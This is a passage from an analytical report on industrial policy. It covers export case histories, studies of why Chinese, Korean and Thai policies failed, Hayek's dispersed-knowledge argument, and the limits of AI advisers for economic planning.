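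The northern state of Penang had instead opened a free trade zone in 1972 and invited foreign electronics companies to assemble their products there. Intel was among the first to arrive. These companies brought their own designs and customers, so Penang's officials had to judge only whether foreign firms would come and whether local workers could do the jobs, not which chips would sell. The two projects differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that foreign ownership made the difference. Still, Intel already had a Malaysian plant when it was considering Costa Rica in 1996, and in 2025 it moved some of its Costa Rican work to Malaysia.

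### Oil exporters: Indonesian plywood and Nigeria

Countries that depend on oil have reason to develop other exports, and Indonesia developed plywood. In the 1970s it exported most of its logs unprocessed to plywood makers in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. From 1981 the government cut back log exports and tied logging rights to investment in plywood mills, and in January 1985 it banned log exports. Foreign partners supplied the technical and marketing skills. Rhee and Belot report that plywood exports rose from $483 million in 1983 to $2 billion in 1987. By then Indonesia had almost 70% of the world market for hardwood plywood, and only oil and gas earned it more foreign currency.

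Indonesia did not need an adviser to suggest plywood, because its customers were already making it from Indonesian logs. It is harder to judge whether the ban benefited the country. Indonesia gave up money from selling logs, and the ban probably gave the mills cheaper wood than they could have bought on an open market. Rhee and Belot expressly left that question aside, so their figures show that the mills exported a great deal but not whether Indonesia gained overall.

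Nigeria's exports shifted much less toward new products. After inflation, they grew from $14.9 billion in 1996 to $79.6 billion in 2008, according to *African Export Successes* (Easterly and Reshef, 2016). Products that Nigeria already exported in 1996 accounted for 95% of the growth and new ones for 6%, compared with 43% for new products in the median African country. These percentages slightly exaggerate the gap, because Nigeria's oil sales grew so much that other products' share was small. Six per cent of Nigeria's growth is still nearly $4 billion, almost three times Uganda's total exports in 2008. However, Nigeria began exporting liquefied natural gas in 1999, so much of this new trade may be petroleum classified under another heading.

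### African export successes

Easterly and Reshef wanted to know how African export successes came about. They analysed United Nations trade records and then interviewed exporters in Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania.

A few products dominate each country's exports in the trade records. The largest export made up 48% of the total in the average African country, compared with 28% elsewhere, and the tenth largest made up about 1% in both groups. NYU DRI's *African export success* (2010), Easterly's own summary, stresses that Africa resembles the rest of the world in this. The leading products also change quickly, as these examples show.

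| Country and product | Earlier rank and value | Rank and value in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, cut flowers | 54th in 2001, $174,000 | 4th, $105 million |
| Ethiopia, other fresh vegetables | 182nd in 2001, $2,000 | 5th, $83 million |
| Uganda, cement | 126th in 1995, $81,000 | 3rd, $78 million |
| Ghana, cashews and similar nuts | 67th in 1996, $709,000 | 4th, $119 million |
| Ghana, unwrought aluminium | 6th in 1996, $112 million | 132nd, $447,000 |

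Easterly and Reshef measured how much the order of a country's exports changes using rank correlation, which is 1 when products keep the same order and 0 when the old order is unrelated to the new one. For a country's top 50 exports, the correlation over roughly a decade averaged 0.25 in Africa and 0.20 elsewhere, and world prices explained little of the change. For all products, the correlation was 0.54 in Africa and 0.79 elsewhere. The past is therefore a better guide to the whole range of a country's exports than to the order of its top products, which planners mostly care about.

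Some of the churn may be due to bad record-keeping. Easterly and Reshef compared what Rwanda reported selling in leather goods with what its customers reported buying, and found essentially no correlation. Exports from landlocked countries are especially hard to track, because officials may record Rwandan coffee that leaves through Mombasa as an export to Kenya. Any AI system that ranks products from these records has the same errors in its data.

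One of the exporters interviewed found a new product by luck. Harko Bhagat, who had trained as a chemical engineer, began exporting prawns from Tanzania because an acquaintance in London asked for some. In 1992 or 1993 he heard by word of mouth that Europe and America were short of white fish. He knew Lake Victoria had plenty, so he built a small processing plant with his own money. The buyer he had lined up backed out, but others came, and Nile perch became a major export. An adviser could perhaps have spotted the shortage in price data, but it would also have had to know about the fish in the lake and find someone willing to risk money on exporting them.

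Rwanda's specialty coffee began with advice from an American-funded project. District mayors asked the project's staff which activities could raise villagers' incomes, and the staff settled on specialty coffee after studying local conditions. They also helped farmers form cooperatives, build washing stations and meet buyers. By 2009 specialty coffee made up 23% of Rwanda's coffee exports by weight and 32% by value.

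Ethiopia's shoe industry also had plenty of government and aid support, but only limited success. One exporter explained the problem by pointing to a cowherd who was beating a cow. The scars spoiled the leather, a cause that trade databases don't record.

Easterly and Reshef conclude that finding new exports is "a very uncertain voyage of discovery" that may suit private entrepreneurs in fairly free markets. But in their own example of cut flowers, Uganda's exporters collapsed when fuel prices rose while Ethiopia's boomed, partly because Ethiopia's growers had larger blooms and partly because they had subsidies and foreign aid. Easterly and Reshef also did not test whether anyone had foreseen the successes, which would have required predictions made beforehand, including predictions about products that failed.

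### What the histories leave out

Easterly and Reshef interviewed only successful exporters, whom they reached through contacts, and Rhee and Belot deliberately chose eleven success stories. Both pairs are open about this, but the selection weakens Rhee and Belot's main finding, that nearly every success had a "catalyst", usually a foreign firm or a well-connected local one. If 90 of 100 export ventures have a foreign partner, and one in ten succeeds with or without one, nine of the ten successes will have a foreign partner even though having one made no difference.

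Failures are common and leave few records. Easterly and Reshef cite research by Besedes and Prusa showing that most new trade relationships end within two years. They also mention Peru, where several separate attempts to grow artichokes for export failed before growers pooled their efforts. Few people would have written about those attempts if the pooled effort had also failed.

Hindsight also makes the choices look easier than they were. Clothing now seems an obvious choice for Bangladesh and a national car an obvious mistake for Malaysia. But the World Bank also doubted South Korea's steel mill, which succeeded, and an adviser cautious enough to reject the car might have rejected the mill too.

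The published writing that language models learn from probably includes many accounts of Desh and Intel but hardly any of the failed artichoke growers. A model can therefore answer fluently if a ministry asks which exports have worked for countries like its own, but it will have much less evidence on how often such attempts fail.

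## Why policies failed: sector choice, capture and support that was not withdrawn

Studying why policies fail requires a record that includes the failures. China has one because its governments announce industrial policies in official documents, which stay on file whatever happens to the policy. The main archive, at Peking University's law school, holds more than three million documents. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, found that officials had later cancelled 229,323 of them. No research team could read them all, so economists have begun to use language models to analyse them.

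### Sector choice: what Chinese cities backed

For *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) ran language models over 3 million documents that central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022. The models classified a document as industrial policy if it contained specific government measures, favoured particular industries or activities, and aimed at the long-run structure of the economy. These criteria excluded Covid relief and vague hopes for growth. About 770,000 documents qualified. For each one, the models extracted the industries it targeted (out of 432 standard categories), the tools it used and the higher-level policies it cited.

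Language models sometimes invent things, especially when given long documents. The researchers therefore had the models copy out the relevant passages before classifying them, and then checked that those passages appeared in the document. For the most important decisions they combined the answers of several models, and they checked a random sample by hand. They also tried a keyword search using 518 telltale words from titles, which found fewer than half as many policies. The hand checks are better evidence than this comparison, which favors the models because the researchers chose the words by how often the models flagged documents containing them.

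A Chinese city targets about 7% of industries in a given year. To see whether cities choose sensibly, Fang and colleagues calculated each city's revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in each industry from the registered capital of local firms instead of from exports. Cities favoured industries in which they already specialised, but only slightly. An industry whose RCA was one standard deviation higher, relative to the rest of the province, was 5.9% more likely to get support. Because the researchers' equation is multiplicative, this appears to mean a rise from 7% to about 7.4%.

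Richer cities favoured the industries they specialised in more than poorer cities did. Poorer cities favoured industries that already held a large share of local capital, whether or not the city was unusually strong in them. Fang and colleagues see this as a possible sign of capture, since a city's biggest industries may also have the most influence over its government.

Countries also tend to back what they are already good at. *Measuring Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a text classifier that sorts government measures by their stated purpose. The purpose matters because governments use the same tool for different ends. Brazil's tariff increase on telecommunications equipment was industrial policy because it was meant to strengthen the country's own technology sector. Another government raised tariffs to increase its revenue, and a third restored tariffs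 on staple foods that it had lifted while food prices were rising, but neither measure was industrial policy.

The team had people label a sample of measures from Global Trade Alert, a database of government actions that affect trade, and trained a language model on the labels. A simpler model that used only the type of measure, such as a tariff or a loan, predicted the labels poorly. The team also tested the language model on the sanctions that followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which were not in its training data. It correctly classified the overwhelming majority as not being industrial policy.

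Between 2010 and 2022, industrial policies made up 44% to 63% of the measures with an identifiable goal. The typical one came from a rich country and supported a sector in which that country already had a revealed comparative advantage (RCA) above 1. The method relies on the goals governments state, so it would count a measure as industrial policy even if a minister used "to strengthen the national industry" as a pretext for protecting a friend's factory.

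A government that already supports its strongest export industries will learn little from a tool that ranks products by export strength. That support may still be a mistake, because an industry that exports well may not need it. Neither study measures market failures, so neither shows how many of these choices were mistakes.

### Copying and overcapacity

Chinese cities also tend to follow higher levels of government, targeting the industries that their province targets in the same year and, to a lesser degree, those that the central government targets. The tendency is stronger in poorer cities and in provinces where more mayors compete for promotion. It weakened until 2013 and then grew again as Beijing tightened its control. Luo and colleagues suggest that the shift came because officials used to win promotion by pioneering new policies, but after 2013 won it by carrying out central ones.

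Officials who move between cities also bring their favourite industries with them. Fang and colleagues found that a city was about 9% more likely to target an industry if its new mayor or party secretary came from another city that had targeted it, even though the industry's local prospects had not changed.

Copied policies were followed by weaker results than the originals. Fang and colleagues ranked China's cities by when each first backed an industry. Firms' revenue and profit rose in the pioneering cities, but rose less or even fell in later ones. The later cities were less likely to choose industries that suited them, and they relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land than on harder ones such as research support or help for clusters of suppliers. Fang and colleagues call all these findings descriptive. Cities that move first may have better governments, in which case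 their followers would have done worse with any policy.

Luo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They measured how well a policy suited a place by its existing supply chains and where private firms already wanted to invest. Central government industrial policies fitted worse than local ones, and better-fitting policies did more for output, patents and exports. They also note that local policies still fit better even though the central government knows far more about local conditions than it once did, so better data in the capital evidently did not solve the problem.

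Local control has a drawback too. Officials competing for the same promotion avoid adopting each other's good ideas, because that would make a rival look clever. Luo and colleagues calculate, very roughly, that the losses from central control have still outweighed the gains.

Overcapacity, meaning more factories than the market can keep busy, is harder to blame on ignorance. A city may have good reasons to choose solar panels, but if 300 cities have the same reasons, they will build too many factories. Fang and colleagues found that cities' lists of targeted industries grew more alike over time, and that cities whose lists resembled their neighbours' traded less with the outside. They suggest overcapacity and poor copying as two possible explanations for latecomers' weak results. An AI adviser that gave every city the same ranking would make overcapacity worse unless it accounted for the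 other cities' plans.

Some of the surplus is also deliberate. In March 2026 China's planning agency announced that it would "allow appropriate surplus capacity" in emerging industries, according to Trivium China's *Beijing targets “appropriate surplus capacity” in emerging industries* (2026). The National Board of Trade Sweden (2026) argues that persistent overcapacity is a structural feature of China's development model. A forecast of surplus capacity is therefore no use as a warning to a government that wants the surplus.

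### Capture: how support creates its own defenders

Policies can be captured without bribery or even a bad initial decision. Juhász and Lane (2024), in *The Political Economy of Industrial Policy*, explain how a sensible policy can become permanent because of who gains from it and who pays for it.

Suppose a tariff costs each of 10 million households 5 a year and earns one manufacturer 30 million a year. The country loses 20 million a year overall. But no household has reason to spend more than 5 a year fighting the tariff, while the manufacturer could spend almost 30 million a year defending it and still profit.

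The policy then increases the number of people who want to keep it. Firms enter the industry because of the support and hire workers, who vote. Fang and colleagues found that subsidies and cheap land were among the tools that brought in the most new firms in China, and that tools meant to encourage entry tended to be associated with lower productivity. Politicians who want to stay in power now have a new reason to renew the support. If the firms expect a renewal, they have less reason to cut their costs. By the time the support is due to end, they depend on it and can truthfully tell the minister that jobs are at stake.

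In 1848 John Stuart Mill brought the idea of temporary protection for young industries into mainstream economics. Correspondents later told him that people were using his argument to justify permanent tariffs. In 1868 he replied that such industries "raise up private interests" that combine to make a temporary measure permanent, as they had in the United States. By then he thought an annual treasury grant was safer, because a government was less likely to keep paying it forever.

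The same process can also protect a good policy, so lobbying to keep a policy does harm only if the policy should have ended. Most economists want governments to price carbon emissions, but the costs fall immediately on powerful industries, and only 24% of global emissions face any price at all. Subsidies for wind and solar power create companies and jobs that later benefit from a carbon price. Juhász and Lane cite a study by Meckling and co-authors in which green industrial policies came before carbon pricing in nearly two-thirds of cases.

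The statistical evidence on capture is less clear than the theory. China has required listed companies to report the direct subsidies they receive since 2007, and Branstetter, Li and Ren (2023), in *Picking winners?*, compared those subsidies with the companies' TFP. Less productive firms received more money, and their productivity grew more slowly afterwards. Even subsidies that officials labelled for research or new equipment did not speed up productivity growth.

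SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that the Chinese government subsidies it studied rose from $4 billion in 2008 to $29 billion in 2018, and that a firm's size was the best predictor of whether it received them. Subsidised firms employed more people at first and fewer later, possibly because some had manipulated their job numbers to qualify.

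This doesn't prove that subsidies made firms less productive, because officials may have given money to firms that were already in decline. Listed companies are also unusual, and direct subsidies are only part of the help Chinese firms get. Fang and colleagues found a more mixed result in tax records from a sample of more than a million firms. Productivity rose briefly after a city began supporting an industry, and research support had the strongest link with productivity of any policy tool. The two studies disagree about research subsidies, and neither is conclusive.

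It is also unclear whether large, unproductive firms captured the policy. Officials may have paid them to keep people in work, and Branstetter and colleagues suggest that political and social aims may have outweighed efficiency. Either way, officials had information about productivity, because listed companies publish their accounts. A better ranking of firms would have helped only if officials had wanted to use it, and the lowest-ranked firms would have had a strong reason to lobby whoever produced it.

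### Administration: the same policy in different hands

It is hard to measure how much a policy's results depend on the people who run it, because the best officials often get the most promising jobs. South Korea's export promotion offices come close to an experiment. Between 1965 and 2000, Korea ran these offices in 87 countries and moved their managers to a different country every three years. *Bureaucrats and the Korean Export Miracle* (Barteska and Lee, 2024) uses these moves to separate the manager's effect from the market's, since managers left on schedule and not when business was good or bad.

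The policy raised Korean exports by 38% on average. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised them by another 37%, so Barteska and Lee conclude that one a standard deviation worse than average achieved essentially nothing. If ability follows a bell curve, about one manager in six was at least that bad.

Better managers seem to have raised exports partly by telling Korean firms what foreigners wanted. When a country's demand for imports grew, Korean exports to it grew more if the local office had a good manager. Managers also learned on the job. If demand for a product happened to be growing during a manager's first posting, Korea sold more of that product in the countries where that manager was posted later.

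This is some of the best evidence that information matters to industrial policy, but the offices helped exporters find customers and did not decide which industries Korea should support. In a 1976 survey cited by the World Bank, Korean manufacturers rated export promotion more highly than any other kind of government intervention.

Thailand tried to copy Korea's industrial policy in the 1970s but lacked officials able to carry it out. Its technocrats wanted exports, and a 1972 law promoted them, but the government kept high tariffs on the machinery and materials that exporters needed. It did so because the industries protected by those tariffs were important to it. Exporters were supposed to get tariff rebates, but these were too small and officials managed them badly. The Board of Investment could not monitor the firms it supported. Things improved in the 1980s, after an economic crisis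 and after a new government invested in the civil service and devalued the currency twice. By 1983 export credit covered more than half of Thailand's exports. Juhász and Lane argue that virtually every successful industrial policy has involved similar new investment in the government itself.

Fernandes and Reed list 15 tools of industrial policy and match them to countries by the size of the home market, the government's ability and the room in its budget. Industrial parks are feasible everywhere, while skills programmes need capable officials. Tariffs need a large home market, as do rules that require foreign firms to share technology in return for market access.

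In the foreword, the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, argues that poorer governments get industrial policy wrong "far too often" because they choose blunt tools. One of his examples is tariffs, which average 12% in the 25 poorest economies, twice the level in rich countries. This example is weaker than it looks, because Juhász and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of tariffs have nothing to do with industrial policy, and poor countries often use them to raise revenue.

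A language model could apply the framework to any country in seconds. Rating the government's own ability is harder, because the officials who supply the answer have an interest in a high score.

### Withdrawal: why governments cannot promise to stop

Economists call the problem time inconsistency. A government announces the best plan, such as eventually ending support, but is better off doing something else when the time comes to carry it out.

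Suppose a government promises a manufacturer five years of protection. In this invented example, the firm can spend 100 on better methods and then earn 150 without help, a gain of 50. If it doesn't invest, it earns 80 if the government extends the protection, but closes and earns nothing if the protection ends. The firm will therefore invest if it expects the protection to end on time, but not if it is sure of an extension, because 80 is more than 50. If it hasn't invested after five years, the government must choose between extending the protection and letting the factory close, so it extends the protection.

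The government and the firm both have enough information to work out on the first day what will happen. The government's promise does not need to be fully credible to get the firm to invest. Investing gives the firm a certain 50, while not investing gives it 80 only if support is extended, so it invests as long as it thinks the chance of an extension is below 62.5%.

Policies can also fail because firms hold back from risky investments when they think the next government will cancel the support. Juhász and Lane see this problem in green industrial policy in North America and Europe. A planner has to convince firms that support will last long enough but will eventually end.

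The Chinese documents suggest that support tends to last. Fang and colleagues estimate that an industry a city targeted one year was roughly 45% more likely to be a target the next year, and that this link weakened when the city got a new leader. About 70% of the industrial policy documents were supportive, and only 1.5% sought to limit or phase out an industry. The 1.5% understates how often governments end support, because they can also let it lapse quietly.

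One remedy is to write an end date into the law. Juhász and Lane discuss Harrison's proposal for policies that expire by design. This helps, but a legislature can later postpone the end date, as Argentina did in Tierra del Fuego. Fernandes and Reed add that automatic termination rules may end policies too early. Korea's heavy-industry exports did not respond fully until the 1980s, and a strict five-year rule would have ended support for some of those industries before then.

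Another remedy is to give the decision to people who do not need votes, as many countries do with interest rates. Taiwan's Industrial Development Bureau withdrew protection from local makers of video recorders when they failed to become competitive abroad. But governments rarely delegate such choices, because support for industry creates winners and losers and politicians want to control who they are. International rules can partly serve the same purpose, and the European Union already limits the aid its members give to firms.

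### Export targets as a test that firms could fail

South Korea used export results as well as end dates to limit support. In the 1960s it developed checks on export incentives, so that only firms that had shown they could export were eligible. A firm had to find foreign customers who were free to buy elsewhere, and the government could then compare the firm's sales with what it had promised. A firm that fell short could lose its support.

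Domestic sales would have been a much worse test, because a tariff can make a bad product sell well at home, as it did for Malaysia's national car. Foreign buyers are not swayed by a firm's connections in the ministry. The export test also reduced what officials needed to know, since they could read a sales figure without understanding steel or shipbuilding. And a failing firm found it harder to argue that it would soon succeed.

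The export test has weaknesses. A firm can meet an export target by selling at a loss abroad and making up the money at home. Exports also show whether a firm can compete, not whether it benefits the rest of the economy, which was the reason for supporting it. Kim and colleagues estimate that Korea's heavy-industry drive of the 1970s left a lot of capital in the wrong plants despite the test.

Above all, someone has to enforce the conditions on support. Thailand's officials could not attach conditions like Korea's in the 1970s because they could not track the firms. Modern customs data and software would make tracking easy, and an AI system could also help with the information problem of telling a firm that needs more time from one that will never succeed. But a minister would still have to withdraw support from a firm with thousands of workers.

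| Cause of failure | Main evidence | How strong is it? | Was information missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice of industry | Weak link between Chinese cities' choices and their strengths, and worse results for latecomers (Fang and colleagues); central policies fit worse (Luo and colleagues) | Moderate. Very large datasets, but mostly correlations | Partly. Officials also followed superiors to win promotion |
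| Too many places choosing the same industry | Cities' targets grew more alike (Fang and colleagues) | Weak on the cause of overcapacity | Partly. Cities needed to know each other's plans and have a reason to hold back |
| Capture | Mill's letters and later theory (Juhász and Lane); subsidies to less productive Chinese firms (Branstetter and colleagues) | Convincing theory, ambiguous statistics | Mostly not |
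| Weak administration | Korean export managers (Barteska and Lee); Thailand in the 1970s | Strong for Korean export promotion, thinner elsewhere | Partly. Good managers supplied market information |
| Support that never ends | Theory, a few case histories and persistent targeting in China | Strong logic, few statistics | Not for keeping the promise, but yes for telling slow starters from failures |

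## What a planner cannot know: the theory of dispersed knowledge

People who say a ministry "cannot know" which industry to support may mean any of four things, and a better adviser would help with some far more than others.

A ministry planning industrial policy can face four different problems. It may have too much to compute, since a new shipyard takes steel, power and welders from other industries, and tracing the effects through every industry means solving thousands of equations together. The facts it needs may be scattered, as when a factory owner knows that a machine stands idle two days a week and the ministry doesn't. It may need know-how that nobody has written down, which economists call tacit knowledge. Desh Garments, for example, had to send its recruits to Korea to train because it could not buy a manual. Finally, the fact may not exist yet, as with the cost of farming salmon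 in Chile before anyone had tried it.

### Hayek's argument, premise by premise

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) answered fellow economists such as Oskar Lange, who thought a central board could run a whole economy. Hayek conceded that if one mind knew everyone's wants, every resource and every technique, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. But no mind knows all this, because separate people hold the facts in incomplete and often contradictory pieces.

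Hayek allowed that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to pick the right experts. But the committee would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include the shipper who fills half-empty steamers and the trader who spots a price difference between two towns.

Hayek thought such facts changed all the time, so a board could not collect them once and draw up a long plan. Official statistics would not help much either, because they lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine whether a particular deal makes sense. He concluded that the people who know the circumstances should make the decisions.

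Those people know little about the rest of the economy, but they can learn what they need to know from prices. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing why.

Hayek's argument rests almost entirely on scattered facts that go out of date. It doesn't depend on limits to computing, which he set aside at the start. Unwritten know-how plays a small part, since the owner of an idle machine could easily describe it but has no reason to tell the ministry. The argument doesn't cover facts that don't exist yet, because Hayek asked how to use resources that somebody in society already knows about.

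The argument is also weaker against industrial policy than against central planning. Hayek opposed a single plan for the whole economy, whereas a government that supports three industries leaves most decisions to firms and prices. Prices also leave out the information an industrial planner most wants. When the price of tin rises, can makers use less of it, but no price reflects how much a pioneering exporter's rivals will learn from its mistakes. However, a subsidy changes the signals firms respond to. If the government pays can makers to expand, they will keep buying tin that other firms need more.

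### Self-discovery: facts that somebody has to pay for

In *Economic Development as Self-Discovery*, Hausmann and Rodrik (2002) start from the premise that nobody knows in advance what it would cost a poor country to make each of the thousands of products that richer countries already make. The country can learn these costs only by trying to make the products.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, trying a new export costs 10 million, and one attempt in four succeeds. A success is worth 100 million to the country, mostly in higher wages once other firms take up the product. But the pioneer earns only 20 million before rivals hire away its engineers and copy the product.

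| | Expected gain from one attempt | Cost | Worth trying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the country | 25% × 100 million = 25 million | 10 million | Yes |
| For the firm | 25% × 20 million = 5 million | 10 million | No |

So no firm tries, and nobody in the country finds out. Patents solve this problem for inventors, but a firm that discovers that an existing product can be made cheaply in Honduras can't patent the discovery.

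The full model has three periods. In the first, firms pay to set up and learn how productive they are. In the second, the successful ones earn profits without competition. In the third, anyone can copy, wages rise, and everyone in the new sector moves to the best product found. If copying is immediate, nobody invests. If copying takes very long, too many firms invest, because the profits they expect exceed the benefit to the country.

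Trying more new products raises the expected productivity of the best one, but each extra attempt adds less. Hausmann and Rodrik assume that a product's productivity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of m attempts then has an expected productivity of m/(1 + m), which is 0.5 for one attempt, 0.8 for four and 0.9 for nine. A government should therefore pay for a number of attempts and then close down all but the best. Tariffs do this badly because they reward firms that copy a product as much as the firm that tried it first. Government loans can be limited to the first firm, but the official who chooses the borrower could favor a friend.

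In the model, even a planner who controls the whole economy has to pay for the attempts. Better judgement doesn't help, because the model makes the strong assumption that every product looks the same until someone tries it. If some products are visibly better bets, a forecast is worth money. Suppose an adviser in the example above could pick products that succeed 35% of the time instead of 25%. The firm's expected gain would rise from 5 million to 7 million, and the subsidy needed to persuade it would fall from 5 million to 3 million. If the success rate were above 50%, the firm would try without any subsidy.

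Hausmann and Rodrik compared what similar countries sold to the United States to show that nobody could have made such forecasts. Bangladesh and Pakistan shared only 6 of their top 25 exports. Bangladesh sold a lot of hats and hardly any bed sheets, and Pakistan did the reverse. South Korea and Taiwan shared 10 of 25. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because two countries can differ for reasons that a good forecaster would have seen, such as an established buyer or a trade quota. A forecast that listed both hats and bed sheets might still have helped a ministry in Dhaka.

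The problem may also be rarer than the model implies. Wei, Wei and Xu point out that the market fails only when discovery costs are in a middle range. Below that range, some firm will try anyway, and above it, the attempt isn't worth making even for the country. Using customs data on Chinese electronics exports, they estimate that missing pioneers are unlikely in large countries but can be a serious problem in small ones. Because the data cover one industry in one very large country, the conclusion about small countries depends heavily on their model.

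### Can AI carry local know-how to the centre?

A country can also buy a technology and still lack the know-how to use it. When Hyundai opened its first shipyard in the early 1970s, it followed designs from a Scottish firm whose small yard had to build ships in two halves. Hyundai copied every specification, but the halves did not fit. In 1874 the Japanese government built a steel furnace at Kamaishi with British equipment and engineers, and closed it after 196 days because of problems with the local fuel. Hausmann and Rodrik take both examples from earlier histories. The Kamaishi failure came partly from a missing fact, not only missing know-how, because nobody had run that kind of furnace on local charcoal and coke.

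In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI will move much of this knowledge out of people's heads, and that control will move with it. Their argument concerns AI that can do all the mental work humans can.

Their reasoning is about who should own what. In a café chain, for example, a manager who owns her café can keep trading if she falls out with headquarters, so she has good reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If headquarters owned the café, she would have less reason to learn this, and headquarters could not run the café well without her. Local ownership is better as long as the knowledge stays in her head. Once software has recorded what she knows, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and coordinate all the cafés at once.

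Headquarters also has to be able to process all that information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that, for a chain of N similar cafés, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here K is the number of cafés headquarters can handle, and λ is the factor by which its coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort. α is the share of that effort's value, before any gain from coordination, that a manager could get alone. With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, headquarters needs a λ of 12 if it can handle 10 cafés, but 1.2 is enough if AI lets it handle all 100.

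Their best example is from the 1980s, when the American cookie chain Mrs. Fields had software that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. They also point out that the four largest American retailers' share of the market has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. That growth fits their argument but began long before modern AI, and they acknowledge that past trends may not predict AI's effects.

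The argument is convincing for cookies because the chain had sold the same product thousands of times. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI does worse on rare cases with little data, though they expect the gap to shrink. An industry that a country has never had is the extreme example of such a case. The chain's headquarters can also install whatever software it likes in the shops because the chain owns them, whereas a private exporter can decide what to tell a ministry.

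The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that knowledge could just as well move from headquarters to local managers. Headquarters has know-how too, in marketing and supply chains for example, and the local manager may be the one following a manual. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand as well as a chain does, and might then not need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts whether a model of the firm can support conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

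Goldfarb's point may matter more for industrial policy than the original argument does. Much of what Daewoo taught Desh was headquarters knowledge. If a language model could explain even part of that to a garment maker in Dhaka, the country would gain an exporter without the ministry needing that knowledge. This would depend on small firms having access to good models, as Goldfarb says decentralisation does in general.

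### A planner with all the data, and people who lie to it

Suppose the planner did get the information. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, examines a computer simulation that compares a planner with two kinds of market. Each simulated economy has 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner sees consumer demand with an average error of about 3%. It then calculates how much every industry must produce, using

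x = Ax + d

where d is what final buyers want, A records how much each industry uses of every other industry's output, and x is the total each must make. In the ordinary market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. The second market has smoother prices and more emergency supply. A separate part of the program scores the results on eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality and pollution.

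The planner scored best, averaging 0.10 against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the improved one (lower is better). It also scored best in each of 100 further economies.

This is very weak evidence for planning, for reasons Fernández Salguero sets out in detail. The program assigns firms to industries at random, and in the economy examined closely, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm and new firms cannot enter them. The planner knows the true values in A and gets a summary of hidden local information, so the program has largely solved Hayek's problem for it. The planner also follows a rule that puts essential goods first, which the scoring rewards, and the program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. Nobody in the simulation discovers a new product. Despite the paper's title, the simulation has no planning by several centres, because the regional offices decide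 nothing.

The simulation is more informative about computing, since it solved the basic equations for 2,600 industries in less than a hundredth of a second. Real planning would be harder, because goods, techniques and buyers change while the planner calculates, but the number of equations is not what stops a ministry from choosing well.

The program also includes a test of lying, in which 1,500 people report how much they need, the planner allocates goods in proportion to the reports, and an audit penalises anyone whose report is far from the audit's estimate. Exaggerating left people worse off on average, and the audit caught 91% of the lies.

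But everyone in this test exaggerated, by between 15% and 140%. That raised the average report, so each liar gained little. One liar among honest people would do better. If the audit's estimate is exact, the program's formula gives an honest person with average needs a score of 1. Someone who exaggerates by 50% scores about 0.83, because the heavy penalty applies to any gap above 24%. Someone who exaggerates by 20% stays under that limit and scores about 1.18, so a small exaggeration is the better strategy.

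Firms that apply for support face the same temptation. A company that would have built its factory anyway has reason to say it needs help. AI can make some lies harder by checking claims against tax, customs and electricity records, but it can't check what the company would have done without the money, because no record of that exists. An adviser that learns from firms' reports will also learn their exaggerations, and once firms find out which figures it relies on, they have reason to manipulate those figures, which was harder to do with Korea's export test.

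### If advice replaces learning

Even an honest and accurate adviser might reduce the knowledge it depends on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own case to make a good decision, as a doctor needs to understand both diseases and the particular patient. People who study their own case also add a little to everyone's general knowledge, though nobody pays them for it. Good AI advice about their case gives them less reason to study it, so general knowledge stops growing and gradually goes out of date.

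AI advice can backfire if people stop learning. Suppose, hypothetically, that a decision succeeds only if both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case are right. General knowledge is right 80% of the time, and people working without AI get their own case right 60% of the time, so they succeed 48% of the time. AI advice raises the 60% to 90%, and success rises to 72%. If people then stop learning and general knowledge falls to 50%, success drops to 45%, which is lower than without AI, though people save the effort of learning.

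In the model, the best AI is therefore moderately accurate. General knowledge can collapse completely if a 1% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than 4%. If effort is less sensitive, knowledge shrinks but does not disappear. Better sharing of what people learn always helps.

The collapse should not be read as a forecast. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique, notes that the result depends on the sensitivity of effort, which has not been measured. It also objects to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already false in fields such as protein structure. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider a version in which AI creates knowledge of its own, and there general knowledge falls without disappearing. The critique cites some evidence of the first step toward collapse, a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website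 where programmers answer each other's questions.

The proposed remedy is less persuasive than the analysis of the problem. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), governments could temporarily suspend such AI and then permanently cap its accuracy. To set the cap, a regulator would have to know how people's effort responds to AI in each field, which is the kind of thing regulators don't know.

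The same logic applies to new exports, because a firm that tries a product, like a programmer who posts an answer, creates knowledge that others can use for free. If firms wait for an official ranking instead of looking for new products themselves, they will make fewer of the unexpected discoveries needed to improve the next ranking. An adviser that lowers the cost of trying products would have the opposite effect, and the model does not show which effect would be larger.

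In another model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*) find that replacing specialised local AI systems with one global system worsens learning on at least one subject, which is a reason for a ministry to keep its own sources.

### Which limits AI loosens

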